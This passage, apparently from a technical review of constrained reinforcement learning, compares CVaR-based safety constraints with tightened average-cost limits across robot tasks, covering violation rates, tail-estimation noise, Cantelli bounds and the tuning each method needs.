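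The third baseline was CPO with a different cost, which was 1 for an episode that exceeded the limit and 0 for any other episode. The average of this cost is the probability of exceeding the limit, so CPO still had an expected-cost constraint, set at 0.02. When the agent just meets this constraint, an average of only two episodes in 100 have any cost, so the signal is as rare as CVaR's.

| Task | Method | Episodes over the limit | Reward |
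|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | CPO | 3.0% | 203 |
| EcoAnt | CVaR-CPO | 3.8% | 123 |
| EcoAnt | CPPO | 4.8% | 48 |
| PointGoal | CPO | 6.0% | 12.1 |
| PointGoal | CVaR-CPO | 1.5% | 6.4 |
| IcyLake | CPPO | 35.4% | About 1 |

On EcoAnt, both CVaR methods did worse than CPO on reward and violations. Neither can have met its constraint, because meeting it would have kept violations within 2%. Limited data is a plausible cause, since each update used only 2,000 steps. If an episode lasts 1,000 steps, an episode from the worst 2% appears about once every 25 updates.

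CVaR-CPO did better on PointGoal, where it kept violations within 2% and CPO didn't, although it earned only about half as much reward as CPO. It still earned more than CPO would have if CPO were used less often to reach the same violation rate. Using the CPO agent in a quarter of episodes and a motionless robot in the rest would reduce violations from 6.0% to 1.5%, assuming the motionless robot has none, but average reward would fall to about 3. CVaR-CPO earned 6.4 at the same violation rate.

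None of the baselines used a tighter average limit on ordinary cumulative cost. On EcoAnt, where the cost is energy and the limit is 150, the guaranteed average limit αd would be 3, and the robot could hardly walk on so little. A much higher average limit might be enough in practice, but the study did not test one.

IcyLake is closer to the three-route example. In the January version of the study, a tile of deep snow cost 2, while a tile of ice cost 0.5 plus a 10% chance of slipping, which added 10. Ice therefore cost less than snow on average (1.5), so lowering an average limit would not by itself move the agent onto the snow. CPO kept crossing the ice. CPPO, with a tail fraction of 0.05 and a cost limit of 15, met its constraint on average but still had some violations. With only five seeds, this is modest evidence for CVaR in a task designed to favour it.

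In the revised study, with a tail fraction of 0.02 and a cost limit of 5.5, CPPO behaved like unconstrained PPO. It reached the goal, earning the full reward of 1, but exceeded the limit in more than a third of episodes. The smaller tail may not be the only reason, because the limit changed too. Each slip also adds a fixed cost, so episodes with equal total costs at the edge of the tail may have weakened the gradient.

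### Estimates that use every episode

Tangri and Calliess's own method, Canary, avoids sampling the tail. Like TRC, it learns the mean cost and the mean squared cost, to which every episode with a cost contributes. It does not assume that costs are Gaussian. Instead, it relies on Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution, and requires

mean + σ√(1/ε − 1) ≤ cost limit

where σ is the standard deviation and ε is the permitted share of violations. At ε = 0.02 the square root is 7, so the mean must be seven standard deviations below the limit. A Gaussian would need only 2.05. If no policy within the trust region satisfies the condition, Canary first brings the mean within the limit and then reduces the combination of mean and variance.

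The left side of this condition is also an upper bound on CVaR at α = ε for any cost distribution, so Canary is also a cautious CVaR constraint. The bound holds because CVaR minus the mean equals the covariance between an episode's cost and a variable that is 1/α in the tail and 0 elsewhere, and a covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations. At α = 0.1, the bound is 123 for the erratic agent, whose CVaR is 120, and 29 for the steady agent, whose CVaR is 25. The Gaussian formula gave 80 and 25.4 for the same two agents.

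A Gaussian estimate is less cautious. On EcoAnt it was too low by a factor of about two million, but that figure overstates the danger for TRC. Canary's agents keep their mean so far below the limit that a Gaussian predicts almost no violations, so a few real ones make the ratio enormous. An agent that just meets TRC's constraint has a mean 1.65 standard deviations below the limit. At that distance, a Gaussian predicts violations in 5% of episodes and Cantelli's inequality allows at most 27%, so the Gaussian estimate could be too low by a factor of about five, which is still serious for a safety limit.

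### What has to be tuned

A designer who lowers an average limit changes one number. Each CVaR method adds something to the average-cost algorithm it builds on.

| Method | Additions |
|---|---|
| Lower average limit | None; the designer chooses a different limit |
| CPPO | Tail fraction, learned threshold, learning rate for the threshold |
| TRC | Tail fraction, critic for squared cost |
| CVaR-CPO | Tail fraction, critic for the distribution of cost |

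Ying and colleagues' published algorithm for CPPO has four learning rates, for the policy, the critic, the penalty weight and the threshold. The last two interact because each threshold update is proportional to the penalty weight, so the threshold hardly moves while the weight is near zero. If the policy changes in the meantime, the threshold will be out of date when the penalty is next needed.

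CPPO was also the only method for which Tangri and Calliess had to search for settings, because its penalty has no established defaults on these tasks. They added a term that raises the penalty in proportion to the current violation, and tried twelve combinations of settings on each task. This took 24 training runs each on EcoAnt and PointGoal, and 60 on IcyLake. They then extended the search and trained the best candidates again with 30 seeds. They selected a strength of 15 for the new term on IcyLake, 60 on PointGoal and 600 on EcoAnt.

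The search did not solve the problem. On IcyLake, all twelve combinations exceeded the limit in 32% to 37% of episodes, and raising the penalty weight to its maximum made no difference. On EcoAnt, a stronger response reduced violations to about twice the permitted rate, but with an even stronger one, training became unstable, violations rose again and the reward collapsed. CVaR-CPO used CPO's standard trust-region settings without any search, so the amount of tuning needed depends more on the optimiser than on CVaR itself.

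Off-policy CVaR methods can need extensive tuning too. Tetteh and Fleming set OQ-SAC's penalty weight between 0.06 and 0.15 on navigation tasks and between 20 and 30 on running tasks, where rewards are much larger. They fixed the weight after an automatically adjusted one failed in a single run on the four-legged Ant, with a final reward of −628 compared with an average of 2,656 for the fixed weight.

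A tightened expected-cost limit is simpler to set than a CVaR limit but harder to transfer to another task, because it relies on the ratio of CVaR to mean cost, which varies widely. For SAC-Lagrangian, Tetteh and Fleming measured ratios from 1.4 on Hopper to 9.5 on a box-pushing task. If those ratios stayed the same as the limit fell, keeping CVaR within 25 would require an average cost of 18 on Hopper and 2.6 on the pushing task, whereas a CVaR limit would be 25 on both.

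CVaR can also rise sharply within a task when a designer reuses the same settings with more hazards. Tetteh and Fleming trained OQ-SAC on the easier Goal task with different numbers of hazards and the same penalty weight. With one, four and eight hazards, the reward stayed near 27 while CVaR rose from 41 to 82 and then 177. With sixteen, the reward fell to 6.8 and CVaR reached 397. This test used only one seed, and it used a fixed penalty instead of a limit.

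Lowering the limit also has diminishing effects. *AutoCost* (2023) tested limits below zero, which no agent can satisfy. CPO came close to zero violations at a limit of −0.1 and reached zero at −1, but lost much of its reward, because an impossible limit makes it reduce cost at every update and ignore reward. PPO-Lagrangian performed about the same as at a limit of zero, where its penalty weight already never falls.

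### Searching for the average limit

A designer can automate the choice of limit with a simple outer loop around ordinary average-cost training:

1. Train an agent with the average limit equal to the CVaR target.
2. Measure its CVaR on fresh episodes.
3. If CVaR is too high, multiply the limit by the target divided by the measured CVaR, then train again.
4. Once one limit has proved too loose and another strict enough, try values between them.

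If costs were exponentially distributed, the first agent would have a mean of 25 and a CVaR of 83. Step 3 would then set the limit to 7.5, and the second agent would meet the target. The rule also corrects for algorithms that overshoot. Tetteh and Fleming's TRPO-Lagrangian agents had a CVaR of 110 at a limit of 25, so the next limit would be 5.7. If the measured mean falls to αd, CVaR must be within the target and the search can end.

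The number of runs needed to find the right average-cost limit grows slowly as the tail gets smaller. For a CVaR target of 25 at α = 0.1, that limit lies between 2.5 and 25 if the algorithm meets its limits exactly. Repeatedly halving this range on a logarithmic scale finds the limit to within 10% in five runs after the first. At α = 0.02, where the range starts at 0.5, it takes six. To match the accuracy of an average-cost gradient, a sampled CVaR method may need 10 times as much data per update at α = 0.1 and 50 times as much at α = 0.02. On this rough count, searching for the average-cost limit takes less data than using the CVaR method, especially for small tails.

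The count leaves out the extra seeds that each limit needs and the steps used for evaluation. Evaluating a single agent on 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps takes a million steps, as many as most of Tetteh and Fleming's training runs, although the designer can use fewer episodes for the early candidates. The search also relies on a lower limit producing a lower CVaR, a relationship that noisy training can obscure. It cannot find Route B, because it varies only the limit on average cost.

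Two papers on controlling chemical processes use the same idea but target a probability instead of a CVaR. *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization* (2020) tightens each constraint by a margin called a backoff. It simulates the controller many times, measures the share of runs that stay within the original constraints, and adjusts the backoffs with a root-finding method until that share reaches the required level. Replacing the share with a measured CVaR would give the loop above.

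*Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization* (2020) looks for the smallest backoff, or tightening of the constraints, that satisfies them with the required probability. It warns that too large a backoff can leave the controller with no feasible policy. Lowering an average-cost limit too quickly carries the same risk.

Adjusting the limit within a single training run would avoid the repeated runs. *Adversarial Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) starts with a generous limit on average cost, then changes it while alternating between raising reward and lowering cost. Its final target is a chosen average cost, so a designer would still need to find the average that gives an acceptable CVaR. EVO comes closer to automating that search because it recalculates its margin from the observed tail.

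### Stricter limits or noisier training?

An agent trained under a CVaR limit can earn less reward because the limit rules out high-reward policies, or because noisy training fails to find the best policy the limit allows. A tightened expected-cost limit can also rule out high-reward policies, but it avoids the noise of estimating the tail of the cost distribution during training.

CPPO's low reward on EcoAnt looks mostly like a training failure. It earned 48 and still exceeded the limit in 4.8% of episodes, while CPO earned 203 with fewer violations. The study does not report how large the violations were, so CPPO's may have been milder, but CPPO never achieved the safety that would justify its lower reward. On IcyLake, the training failure did not lower reward and appeared only as violations.

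The difference in reward on PointGoal is harder to judge. CVaR-CPO met the 2% limit and CPO did not, so some of the difference probably comes from CVaR-CPO's stricter behaviour, and noise may account for the rest.

Larger batches could help separate reward lost to the CVaR limit itself from reward lost to noisy training. The best reward available under the limit does not depend on how many episodes the algorithm collects before each update. If a tenfold increase in batch size, with the same number of updates, raised CVaR-CPO's reward without raising its CVaR, the gain would be reward previously lost to noisy training. Tangri and Calliess gave every method the same batch size and number of steps on each task, so their results don't show how much of the lost reward more data would recover.
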